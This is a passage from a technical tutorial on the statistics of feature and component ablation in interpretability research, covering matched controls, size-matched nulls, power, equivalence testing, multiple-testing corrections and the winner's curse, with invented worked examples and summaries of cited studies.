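Removing the invented feature lowers the logit difference by 0.020. So far we have compared that drop with zero, with its spread across prompts and with a reference gap. None of these comparisons shows whether removing another feature would have the same effect. If it would, the drop is not evidence that this feature is special.

### Almost any ablation does some damage

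Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much harm ablating unrelated features can do. They looked for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B that were active on at least 90% of the prompts in a task, such as copying the word that followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. For each task, they zero-ablated all of these features together at the last position of the prompt. Four tasks and three types of SAE gave 12 combinations, with between 4 and 78 features in each. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of other features, with the same number in each set, that activated about as often and as strongly.

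Accuracy started at 100% because the test included only prompts that the unmodified model answered correctly. Ablating the selected features lowered it to between 17.9% and 95.7%, and ablating the random sets lowered it to averages between 92.1% and 98.7%. The published p-values for the random sets range from 9 × 10⁻⁵ down to 7 × 10⁻¹⁶, and they are consistent with a t-test against the unablated 100%. By that test, every group of random ablations also reduced accuracy significantly.

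Ablating the selected features reduced performance more than ablating random ones in all 12 combinations, but sometimes not by much. In the copying task with one type of SAE, ablating the selected features lowered performance by 4.3 percentage points, and ablating random sets lowered it by 1.7, about 40% as much.

### Damage from the replacement value

Some of this damage comes from the replacement value rather than from lost information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the harm from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information about the prompt that the component passed to later layers. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value, which can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or can conflict with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

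Zero, mean and resample ablation all insert a value that doesn't depend on the current prompt, so they all delete the same information. Li and Janson's optimal ablation searches for the constant that does the least damage. This constant also carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing.

For the median attention head or MLP block in GPT-2 small, tested on the IOI task, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. At least 89% of the damage from zero ablation in that component was therefore spoofing. The share could be higher, because even the best constant may mislead later layers a little.

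An SAE feature should be less affected by this, since zero is its normal inactive value. But setting it to zero can still create an unusual combination. After "The keys", for example, the plural feature would be at zero while the rest of the activation still represents a plural noun. Optimal ablation of a single feature takes little compute, because it searches over only one number, the replacement value c. Ablating other features in the same way gives another check, because their results will also include much of the damage that any such replacement causes.

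### Metrics that can't be negative

Comparing with zero is even less informative when the metric can't be negative, as with KL divergence or the absolute size of a change. The average of such a metric is above zero if the output changes at all on a single prompt.

Suppose a second invented feature has no average effect. Removing it raises the logit difference as often as it lowers it, with the same SD of 0.050 as before. If the changes follow a bell curve and the 1,000 prompts are independent, we would expect:

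| Invented example | Mean drop | t | Mean absolute change | t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original feature | 0.020 | 12.6 | 0.043 | 42 |
| Feature with no average effect | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 42 |

The absolute changes give a very large t for both features and hardly distinguish the two. Rounding alone can make their average positive. Kousar and Zia (2026) ran their whole procedure on an image classifier without changing anything in it and measured a KL divergence of 8 × 10⁻⁷ (*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*).

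Accuracy has the same problem when it starts at 100%, as it did for Hoang and colleagues, because an ablation can then only turn right answers into wrong ones. If they evaluated all 50,000 prompts they built for each task, even the smallest average drop from random ablations, to 98.7%, would mean about 650 new errors and no corrections. A paired test on those counts would give a p-value below 10⁻¹⁹⁰.

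KL divergence also depends heavily on how much the ablation removes. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, gives an approximation for small changes. For zero ablation of one feature it becomes:

KL ≈ ½ · f² · (vᵀGv)

The KL divergence caused by ablating a feature depends on the feature's activation and on how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement along its direction. Doubling the activation makes the KL divergence four times as large. In 303 ablations of single SAE features in Pythia-410M, a small open model, the rank correlation between activation and KL divergence was 0.90. A large KL divergence may therefore show only that the feature was very active.

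These metrics are still useful for comparing two ablations. On each prompt, the researcher can subtract the KL divergence the control causes from the KL divergence the target causes. That difference can be negative, so it makes sense to test its average against zero.

### How to build a matched control

A matched control is another feature whose removal resembles the target's in every respect that isn't part of the claim. For the invented feature, the procedure would be:

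1. Keep the SAE, layer, token position, prompts, type of ablation and metric the same.
2. List the other features that are active at that position on about as many of the prompts. Otherwise, inactive prompts would dilute one average more than the other.
3. Keep the features whose removal changes the residual stream by about as much. For zero ablation, the size of that change is the activation multiplied by the length of v, the decoder norm. Some SAEs give every decoder vector a length of 1, in which case it is enough to match the activation.
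4. Decide whether related features may serve as controls. Other plural features belong in the pool if the claim is that this one does something they don't. They should stay out if the claim is that the model uses plural features in general.
5. Draw several dozen controls at random from the remaining features before measuring any of their effects.
6. Ablate each control on all the prompts and average the paired differences, with the same sign as for the target.

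A control can match the target's average activation even if the target is most active on the hardest prompts and the control on the easiest. The two ablations would then disturb different prompts. Matching the activation f times the decoder norm within each template would be stricter, but it would leave fewer candidate controls.

### How unusual is the feature among its controls?

Suppose 50 controls for the invented feature have an average drop of 0.008, and two of them reach 0.020 or more. The excess over the average control is 0.012 logits, so 40% of the original drop is what a typical matched ablation would cause. A p-value based on the controls is:

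p = (1 + controls at least as large) / (1 + controls) = (1 + 2) / (1 + 50) ≈ 0.06

Each 1 in the formula counts the target itself. If the target were another feature from the same pool, it would be equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top three would be 3/51.

This p-value is just above the usual threshold, although the paired t-test against zero gave a t of 12.6. Judging by the controls, about one similar feature in 25 has an effect at least as large. Adding prompts raises t, but it lowers the control-based p-value only if the two controls fall below the target once the averages are more precise.

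We can measure how unusual the target is by counting how many SDs it lies from the average control. Suppose the 50 control averages have an SD of 0.006. The target's effect of 0.020 is 0.012 above their mean, which is 2 SDs, and that number doesn't depend on how many controls there are. A test of whether the controls' mean differs from 0.020 instead divides the gap by the standard error of the mean, which is 0.006 / √50, or 0.00085, and gives a t of about 14. This test has the same weakness as the one against zero, because adding controls makes t grow without making the target any more unusual.

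The number of controls also limits how small p can be. With 50 controls, p can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, even if no control has an effect close to the target's. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls, and reaching 0.001 takes at least 999. Testing many target features requires smaller p-values and therefore more controls.

Hoang and colleagues had 20 random sets per combination, so the smallest possible p was 1/21, or 0.048. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy with the selected features ablated was at least 6 SDs below the average for the random sets. No value in a sample of 20 can lie more than about 4.4 SDs from the sample's average, so none of those random sets can have lowered accuracy as much as the selected features did. The p-value would be 0.048 whether the gap was 6 SDs or 75, and both occurred, which is a good reason to report the gap along with p. But these results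 are for whole groups of features and don't show that any single feature in a group was unusual.

### When the controls differ in more than one way

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used one control per feature. They predicted from the model's weights which tokens each feature promotes, then flagged features whose top tokens resembled one another and whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens. For eight layers each in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took 100 flagged features and zero-ablated each one on the prompt where it was most active. They measured the absolute change in the logit of the feature's own top token.

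Each control came from the same layer, failed all the criteria for flagging, was active at the same position in the same prompt, and had a decoder norm within 5% of the target's. Depending on the layer, between 51 and 99 of the 100 features had such a control. (Cho and colleagues had matched average activation instead.)

Across the 16 layers, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for flagged features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for controls. The flagged feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. In a similar experiment, Liu and Deng removed features they expected to steer the next layer's attention. The median effect was 9 to over 2,000 times that of the controls.

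Part of the difference in logits comes from the metric. Each pair's result depends on a token that the target promotes, and there is no reason for the control to affect that token. The metric suits Liu and Deng's test of whether the weights predict the target's effect. But the metric doesn't show that the control matters less to the model, since the control might strongly affect other tokens.

KL divergence avoids this problem because it covers the whole vocabulary, and by this measure too the flagged features had much larger effects than the controls. But Liu and Deng don't report matching the two groups on activation, and they chose prompts on which the target feature's activation peaked. In layer 16 of Llama, the median KL divergence was about 19 times as large for the flagged features as for the controls. Since KL grows with the square of activation, activations about 4.4 times as large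 would be enough to produce that ratio. In layer 40 of Gemma the ratio was about 750, which would require activations roughly 27 times as large. Unequal activation could plausibly explain the Llama result but is less likely to explain all of the Gemma result.

Rounding may also contribute to the controls' small effects. All eight of their median logit changes in Gemma are multiples of 1/128, as one would expect if the model ran in a 16-bit format. Because the metric is an absolute change, rounding errors can't cancel in the average.

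With one control per feature, the control-based p-value for any single feature can't be below 1/2, so the design can't establish that one particular feature is unusual. It can support a claim about flagged features as a group, because each layer has dozens of pairs.

### Keeping the size and changing the direction

A researcher can also compare an ablation with a scrambled version of the change it makes, instead of looking for similar features. Kousar and Zia did this in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combines attention with another way of moving information between parts of the image. They replaced each block's output with its average over 256 reference images. For comparison, they shuffled the coordinates of the resulting change and added the shuffled change to the residual stream. This size-matched null has the same length and enters at the same place, but no longer points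 in the direction set by the block's computation.

Kousar and Zia tested the 12 such blocks in the smallest model on 50,000 images. Ablating one block, L2B4, lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points (p < 10⁻³⁸), more than ablating any other. The shuffled version lowered it by more, an average of 1.29 points over ten shuffles, and another null, which randomly flipped the sign of each coordinate, lowered it by 1.35. Without these comparisons, a standard analysis would rank L2B4 as the most important block in the model. L2B4 did make the largest change to the residual stream, at a place where the model was unusually sensitive to any change.

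Across the 12 blocks, real and shuffled damage had a rank correlation of 0.83. After correction for multiple tests, real damage was significantly greater than shuffled damage in only one block, where the difference was 0.19 points. The average difference over all blocks was −0.016 points (90% interval −0.044 to +0.016). Before the main runs, Kousar and Zia had decided that differences within ±0.10 points were too small to matter. The whole interval lies inside that range, so they could conclude that the two kinds of damage were practically equal on average. A non-significant difference alone would not have justified that conclusion.

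The null is useful only if shuffled damage sometimes differs from real damage. In two models that use only attention, the difference was significant in 7 of 12 layers (DeiT-Small) and 8 of 12 blocks (Swin-T).

Removing a single MambaVision block also does little damage, and if the damage is only 0.1 points, it can hardly differ from its null by a whole point. When Kousar and Zia divided the typical difference by the typical damage, they got 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. The low absolute differences therefore don't show that what MambaVision's blocks compute is irrelevant. Removing all six attention blocks together did 20.6 points of damage, compared with 7.8 for a shuffled version that kept their changes aligned with one another.

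A single shuffle would have been misleading in some cases. With one shuffle, the first block of Swin-T appeared to do 1.65 points more damage than its null, but with ten shuffles the difference was only 0.32 points.

The same idea would work for an SAE feature: the researcher would shuffle the coordinates of v and subtract f times the result, which matches the size exactly on every prompt. But a shuffled vector is usually not a direction that the SAE has learned, and subtracting it can do too little or too much damage. If later layers respond strongly to only a few directions, a shuffled one will probably miss them and do too little. It can do too much by putting large values into coordinates that are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled change lowered performance by 10.1 points and the real ablation by 1.4. Controls from the same SAE avoid some of these problems,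 so it is worth running both.

### Requiring several comparisons at once

A feature can have a larger effect than its controls and still not have the role that the researcher proposes. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that detect ungrammatical sentences. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one grammatical and one not, from 13 areas of grammar. They selected SAE features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences and ablated them together. A group of features had to pass three tests:

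- F1: Ablation makes the ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than ablating a random set of the same size.
- F2: The log-probability of the grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05 on average, and the change does not differ significantly from that of the random set.
- F3: The ungrammatical sentences gain more than the grammatical ones, again compared with the random set.

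The six models gave 78 combinations of model and area. Of these, 59 passed F1, 12 passed F2 and 15 passed F3, counting only results that also met the study's significance requirement. Only one combination passed all three in the same layer. Most of the selected features affected grammatical sentences too, so ablation alone would have wrongly suggested grammar detectors in most combinations.

F1 may be easy to pass because the random sets matched the selected features only in number. Features were selected by the average difference in their activation between the two kinds of sentence, which favours very active features. Ablating the random sets therefore probably removed much less from the residual stream than ablating the selected features, and we don't know how many groups would pass F1 against controls matched in activation.

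F2 counts a non-significant difference towards a pass, so, unlike an ordinary significance test, it gets harder to pass with more sentences. For irregular word forms in GPT-2, ablation changed the grammatical sentences by 0.016, well within the limit of 0.05, while the random set changed them by 0.029. The group failed because the 0.013 difference between the two was significant. A test like Kousar and Zia's checks whether the whole interval lies inside a range fixed in advance, so more precise data would make it easier to pass when the true difference is inside that range.

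The formula for F3 also differs from its description. It subtracts the log-probability of the grammatical sentence from that of the ungrammatical one after ablation, but doesn't subtract the same difference before ablation. The result must be positive, so a group can fail simply because the model still prefers grammatical sentences. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, ablation raised the ungrammatical sentences by 0.263 and the grammatical ones by 0.229, a small difference in the predicted direction, but the group still failed F3 with a value of −0.121. Some failures may therefore reflect the model's original preference rather than a lack of selectivity.

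### Can a control be too similar?

Matching can remove the property that makes a feature important. Suppose the model relies on the invented feature because that feature is more active on plural nouns than most. Comparing it only with equally active controls removes that advantage. The same problem may apply to L2B4. Its ablation made the largest change of any block, and a block may well matter because its output is large. The loss of 1.13 points is real, even though Kousar and Zia's null shows that it doesn't depend on what L2B4 computed.

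At the extreme, controls could be matched to the target on both activation and vᵀGv, the sensitivity of the output to a feature's direction. In Picozzi's 303 ablations, the formula that combines the two had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence. Controls matched on both would therefore have almost the same KL divergence as the target by construction, and the comparison could never show a difference.

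The right controls therefore depend on the claim. If the claim is that the feature matters more than a typical active feature, the controls should be matched to it on layer, position and firing rate, but not on activation strength. Claiming that it matters because of what it represents also requires matching on activation strength and decoder norm. Neither claim justifies matching on how strongly the later layers respond, because that response is part of the effect.

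A researcher can report both comparisons. Suppose another 50 controls, not matched for activation strength, have an average drop of 0.003 and none reaches 0.020. The p-value is then 1/51, or 0.02, compared with 0.06 for the matched controls. The feature's effect would be unusually large for an active feature in that layer, but we couldn't rule out that this is mainly because the feature is so active.

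The researcher should also check whether the two controls that reach 0.020 are plural features that should have been excluded. If both are, they would support the idea that the model uses plural information. Removing them would lower p to 1/49, but the researcher would be changing the pool after seeing the result. Drawing new controls under a rule that excludes plural features would be better.

### Random and untrained networks

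All the controls so far come from a trained model. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose applying the same method to a network with the same architecture but random weights, and comparing the results. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to social emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

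Their own example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its internal activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so its activations unsurprisingly carry some information about the words. But the network had learned nothing about sentiment, so the result can't show how a trained model represents it.

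For an ablation study, the equivalent would be to train an SAE on the random network, choose a "plural" feature by the same rule, and ablate it on the same 1,000 prompts. Its average effect is unlikely to be exactly zero either, so t could again be very large. If it is, a large t in the trained model isn't by itself evidence of something the model learned. The raw drops are hard to compare because the two networks' logits may be on very different scales. It is fairer to compare how far each network's chosen feature stands out from matched controls in the same network.

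In tests on probes, comparing with random networks removed some false findings and made the remaining effects considerably smaller. But Méloux and colleagues call this comparison "a very low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in almost every way, so a feature can easily pass without having the role the researcher proposes. The 50 matched controls are a harder test for the invented feature because they come from a network that has learned the same grammar.

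## How many prompts are needed, and what if the feature was picked from thousands?

The invented experiment tests one feature, chosen in advance, on 1,000 prompts from 20 templates. If the prompts were independent, about 50 would have been enough to detect the effect. Many real studies start with every feature in an SAE and keep the one with the most striking result. Such studies need more prompts, and they probably overestimate the chosen feature's effect.

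### Power

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true effect has a particular size. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true mean were exactly that far away, half of all samples would fall short and the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true mean has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 SDs below its centre. The true mean is d_z · √n standard errors from zero, so:

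d_z · √n = 1.96 + 0.84, which gives n ≈ 7.85 / d_z²

| True d_z | Mean drop if the SD is 0.050 (invented example) | Independent prompts for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 785 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 3,140 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of prompts. (The t-test needs about two more than the formula gives, which matters only in small samples.)

The researcher has to guess d_z before the experiment, and a small pilot estimates it poorly. The first four invented prompts gave a d_z of 0.68, which would suggest using 17 prompts. If the true value is 0.4, an experiment with 17 prompts has power of only about a third.

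A modest sample is sometimes enough. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reproduced its patching results from 50 pairs of prompts when it used 100, and the larger sample only narrowed the intervals. Doubling a sample narrows an interval by about 29%. The study kept a pair only if the model answered both prompts correctly, so the model's accuracy limited the sample size, and the results apply only to such pairs.

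### More templates or more prompts?

The formula counts independent prompts. With k templates, m prompts in each and a within-template correlation of ρ, the standard error is:

standard error = SD · √( ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(k · m) )

Adding prompts to the existing templates shrinks only the second term. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.3, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.050 × √(0.3/20), or 0.0061, so the invented experiment's standard error of 0.0063 is already close to the minimum for 20 templates.

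Suppose the researcher wants 80% power to detect a drop of 0.010, half the size of the invented one. There are several ways to get it:

| Prompts per template (invented example) | Templates needed | Total prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about 200 | about 200 |
| 5 | about 90 | about 450 |
| 50 | about 64 | about 3,200 |
| unlimited | about 61 | unlimited |

Using each template once takes the fewest model runs but requires writing the most templates. It also leaves no way to measure how much the effect varies within a template. Five prompts per template is a reasonable compromise here.

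*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) describes the same limit in its own experiments. It used five random seeds for its prompts but only three main families of natural prompts, and it concludes that adding new, independently designed families would help more than adding templates built from the same rules. It also reports the result for the worst family and repeats the analysis leaving out each family in turn. Both are good checks when there are too few groups for a reliable standard error.

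### Correct and incorrect answers

If the metric is accuracy, the answer to each prompt can stay right, stay wrong, go from right to wrong or go from wrong to right. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the answers that change. If ablation has no effect on average accuracy, a changed answer is equally likely to have gone either way.

If b answers change from right to wrong and c change from wrong to right, the exact test gives the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c. When b + c is large, the statistic (b − c)²/(b + c) gives a good approximation to this test, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

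In the earlier invented set of 1,000 nearly undecided prompts, 32 answers went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.004. The p-value would be the same if the other 956 prompts did not exist, or if there were a million of them, because an unchanged answer doesn't favour either direction. The unchanged answers do affect the effect size, since a net loss of 20 answers is 2 percentage points out of 1,000 prompts but only 0.002 points out of a million.

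The exact test can't give p below 0.05 unless at least six answers change, and if only six change, they must all change in the same direction. If three quarters of the changes are losses, 80% power takes about 30 changed answers. Only about 2 answers in 10,000 change on the original invented prompts, so getting 30 changes would take about 150,000 prompts. Using the logit difference, about 50 prompts are enough to detect the same ablation. McNemar's test also assumes independent prompts, so prompts that share a template cause the same problem as before.

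### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is negligible, because the experiment may have been too small. To show that the effect is negligible, the researcher needs to set a smallest effect of interest before seeing the data. This is the smallest change that would matter for the claim. Suppose it is 0.05 logits for the invented feature. A drop of that size would lower the odds of "are" over "is" by about 5%.

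Lakens recommends equivalence testing and published a practical guide to it in 2017. The usual method runs two one-sided tests. In this example, one tests whether the true drop is below 0.05, and the other tests whether it is above −0.05 (meaning any rise is smaller than 0.05). If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the average effect is smaller than 0.05 in either direction. This is equivalent to Kousar and Zia's rule that the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside the chosen range of −0.05 to 0.05. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test excludes 5% on one side.

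| Invented experiment | 90% interval for the drop | Significantly above zero? | Shown to be smaller than 0.05? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 prompts | −0.015 to 0.055 | no | no |
| 5 templates, 200 prompts each | −0.006 to 0.046 | no | yes |
| 20 templates, 50 prompts each | 0.009 to 0.031 | yes | yes |

The logit difference drops by an average of 0.020 in all three experiments. The experiment with four prompts is inconclusive. The one with 20 templates shows that removing the feature lowers the logit difference on average, but by less than the amount that matters.

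This conclusion depends on the threshold. If the smallest effect of interest were 0.025, the same data would not be enough to conclude that the drop is too small to matter. That would take roughly 190 templates if the true drop is 0.020. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the interval could get either answer. Equivalence also applies only to the average. A feature whose ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.145 on 14% of prompts and does nothing on the rest would also pass the equivalence test, although the effect on those prompts is nearly three times the original threshold.

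### Errors of sign and size

Even a significant result can mislead if the study had low power. In 2014, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described two errors that are common among such results. The estimate can have the wrong sign (type S) or be much too large (type M, for magnitude).

With the invented standard error of 0.0063, a drop must be at least 0.012 to be significant. If the true drop is 0.002, every significant estimate is at least six times too large. The next table uses a bell-curve approximation and varies the true drop while keeping the standard error fixed.

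| True drop (invented example) | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration when significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.020 | 89% | under 0.1% | 1.1 times |
| 0.010 | 36% | under 0.1% | 1.7 times |
| 0.005 | 13% | 2% | 3.1 times |
| 0.002 | 6% | 18% | 7.4 times |

A sign error would be serious in an ablation study, because the researcher would report that a feature supports an answer when the feature works against it.

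Gelman and Carlin advise taking the plausible true effect from outside the study. Using the study's own estimate of 0.020 in this table would be circular, because that estimate may already be inflated. The matched controls, whose average drop was 0.008, are a better source. If the target's true effect were that size, the power would be about 25% and significant estimates would average twice the true effect.

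### Testing thousands of features

An SAE for GPT-2 small can have 24,576 features in one layer. If a researcher tested them all at the 5% level and none had any effect, about 1,229 would still be significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a cut-off of p = 0.000002, or a |t| of about 4.75. Small effects can still pass with enough prompts. With 1,000 independent prompts, a feature passes if its d_z is just above 0.15, which is a drop of less than 0.008 logits when the SD is 0.050. With 10,000 prompts, a drop of 0.0024 logits is enough.

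The correction replaces 1.96 with 4.75 in the power formula, which raises the number of prompts needed by only a factor of four, from 49 to about 195 for a d_z of 0.4. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a different kind of test, in which a judge has to tell which of two models wrote a text. For one effect size, 80% power takes 144 judgments at a significance level of 0.05 and 412 at 0.00037, which is 0.05 divided by 135.

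The main alternatives differ in which errors they limit and in what they assume:

| Procedure | Which features pass, out of 24,576 | What it limits to 5% | Dependence between tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni | every p below 0.05/24,576 | chance of any false finding | any |
| Holm | smallest p below 0.05/24,576, next below 0.05/24,575, and so on until one fails | chance of any false finding | any |
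| Benjamini–Hochberg | the k smallest p-values, for the largest k where the kth is at most k × 0.05/24,576 | expected share of false findings among those reported | none, or certain positive kinds |
| e-BH | the k largest e-values, for the largest k where the kth is at least 24,576/(k × 0.05) | expected share of false findings among those reported | any |

Holm's procedure always passes at least as many features as Bonferroni's, but with so many tests the difference is tiny. After 145 features have passed, the next cut-off is only 0.6% higher than the first. Benjamini–Hochberg has a much higher cut-off when many features pass. With 146 passing, it is 146 times Bonferroni's, or about 0.0003.

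Cho and colleagues corrected their 208 layer tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 178 significant results, the cut-off is at least 178 × 0.05/208, or 0.043, so a layer with an uncorrected p of 0.040 could pass. The Bonferroni cut-off would have been 0.00024. On average, up to 5% of the findings that pass Benjamini–Hochberg may be false, or about nine of the 178.

An e-value is another way to measure evidence. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) defines it as a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The probability that it reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value is at least 20 gives a valid test at the 5% level. The e-BH procedure works however the e-values depend on one another. This is useful for ablations because a researcher usually tests all the features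 on the same prompts, and the features act through the same later layers.

These procedures limit how often we report a feature whose true effect is zero, but we have already seen that exact zeros are rare, and a significant effect can still be too small to matter. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, prove a related result for randomised trials in which the outcomes are SAE features, such as features of videos of treated and untreated ants. As the trial grows, the chance that a Bonferroni-corrected test flags every feature with at least some fixed non-zero effect approaches 1, however small that fixed size is. This happens because the t-statistic grows with √n, while the cut-off depends only on the number of features.

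They measure how a treatment changes features, whereas an ablation study changes a feature and measures the output, but the same argument about t and the cut-off applies. For a d_z of 0.01, the expected t reaches 4.75 at about 226,000 independent prompts. To list the features that matter, a researcher could test each effect against the smallest effect of interest instead of zero.

### Why the top feature looks better than it is

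The feature with the largest estimated effect in a search usually ranks first partly by luck. Suppose 500 features are active on the invented prompts, each has a true drop of 0.005, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.0063. The largest of 500 such errors is about 3 standard errors on average, so the top feature would have an estimated drop of about 0.024, nearly five times its true effect and larger than the 0.020 of the feature we have been studying. Statisticians call this overestimation the winner's curse. A correction for multiple testing would change the p-value but not the inflated estimate.

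The remedy is to choose the feature on one set of prompts and estimate its effect on another. The second set has to be new in the right way:

| Where the researcher estimates the top feature's effect (invented example) | Expected drop |
| --- | --- |
| The prompts used to choose it | 0.024 |
| New prompts from the same 20 templates | 0.023 |
| New templates | 0.005 |

Almost all of the error comes from which templates are in the sample, so new prompts from the same templates would have much the same error. If the researcher can't write more templates, they can choose the feature on ten of them and estimate its effect on the other ten. This raises the standard error of the final estimate from 0.0063 to 0.0089.

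Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied such a split to attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model saw a four-word sequence, then its first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads on 100 prompts, took the five with the largest effects, and measured their effects on 100 other prompts. On the new prompts, the log-probability of the right word fell by an average of 0.412 nats per head (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). Random sets of five heads averaged 0.029, and sets matched by layer averaged 0.051.

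The heads ranked nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974). Selection probably adds little bias when effects are this large and stable. But all the prompts shared one format and one pool of words, so the held-out half tested new words but not new kinds of prompt.

A smaller effect in the same study was less stable. Huang also measured how much more the selected heads mattered for copying than for arithmetic. In the first run, the difference was 0.139 nats, with a p-value of 0.078 against random heads. A larger run with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to in advance, gave only 0.056 nats and a p-value of 0.274. If Huang had reported only the first run, readers might have thought the specialisation was more than twice as large as the second run supports.

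An SAE is itself trained on text, so its training data can also overlap with the data used to select or test features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) therefore split 1,200 sequences, using 60% to train the SAE, 20% to select features and 20% to test the effects of ablating them.

Choosing features by their activations instead of their ablation effects reduces the winner's curse for the ablation, because a feature whose activations stand out by chance won't necessarily have an overestimated ablation effect. But it can also select features with smaller effects. Guo and colleagues chose sets of features by several methods and ablated them on held-out prompts. For every combination of model and task, ablating sets chosen by a gradient-based estimate of the intervention's effect changed the output more than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients.

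### The "keys" audit

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026), Moghadasi and Ghaderi combined a search through thousands of features with a very small ablation experiment. They asked which features are active when GPT-2 small fails at the IOI task. They generated 300 prompts from four templates, 29 names, eight places and eight objects. The model answered 239 correctly and failed on the other 61.

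One study compared the activation of each of the 24,576 features in a layer 8 sparse autoencoder on failed and successful prompts. After Holm's correction, 146 features differed significantly, and 105 had an absolute Cohen's d above 0.8. The top feature had a d of 2.93, with a mean activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its automatic label in a public database was about cryptographic keys.

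The feature was responding to the word "keys", which happened to coincide with failure. The object handed over was "the keys" in 45 of the 300 prompts, and the feature was essentially inactive on the rest. The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts (93.3%), compared with 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis without the keys prompts, the number of significant features fell from 146 to 5. Some of that drop comes from having fewer failures to analyse, but much of the original list probably reflected this one word.

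They then tested whether the feature caused the failures by subtracting its contribution at every token position. If it did, accuracy on the keys prompts should have risen towards the level of the others. Accuracy instead fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from 3 correct answers to 2. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts did not change, as expected, since the feature is inactive on them.

The drop of one answer is no evidence that the feature helps the model. The paper gives only the net change, but McNemar's test has a p-value of 1 for every combination of changed answers that could have produced it. Accuracy was also so close to zero that it could hardly have fallen further.

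The same 45 prompts are much more informative about a rise in accuracy than about a fall. Only three answers were right before ablation, so at most three could have gone wrong. The net loss was one, so ablation corrected at most two of the 42 failures. Even if it corrected two, the exact 95% interval for the share of failures that ablation corrects has an upper limit of about 16%. This rules out the possibility that removing this feature at this layer repairs even a quarter of the failures on prompts like these. Six corrections without any losses would have been enough for a significant result.

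This result doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. Ablation could have moved the logits towards the right name on all 42 failures without changing the answers, and measuring the logit difference in the same runs would have shown this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also note that several features may share the effect, or that the damage may happen before layer 8.

Two further checks weakened the case for this particular feature. A simple classifier trained on the 768 raw activation values predicted failures as well as one trained on the top 100 SAE features; each would rank a random failure above a random success about 93% of the time. The researchers also generated the prompts with five different random seeds. The failure rate on keys prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but the feature ranked first in only one of the five runs. Three other features ranked first in the remaining four, one of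 them twice.

The change in the top-ranked feature isn't surprising. In the original run, the next two features had d values of 2.90 and 2.89, and with 61 failures and 239 successes the standard error of a d this large is about 0.19, so the ranking among them was close to arbitrary. The finding that holds up is that replacing "the keys" in the prompts with another object greatly raises the model's accuracy.

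### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The calculations so far assume that the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. Researchers often check the results as they go, run more prompts if p is, say, 0.08, and stop once it is below 0.05. Testing at ten equally spaced points raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 19%, and a researcher who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

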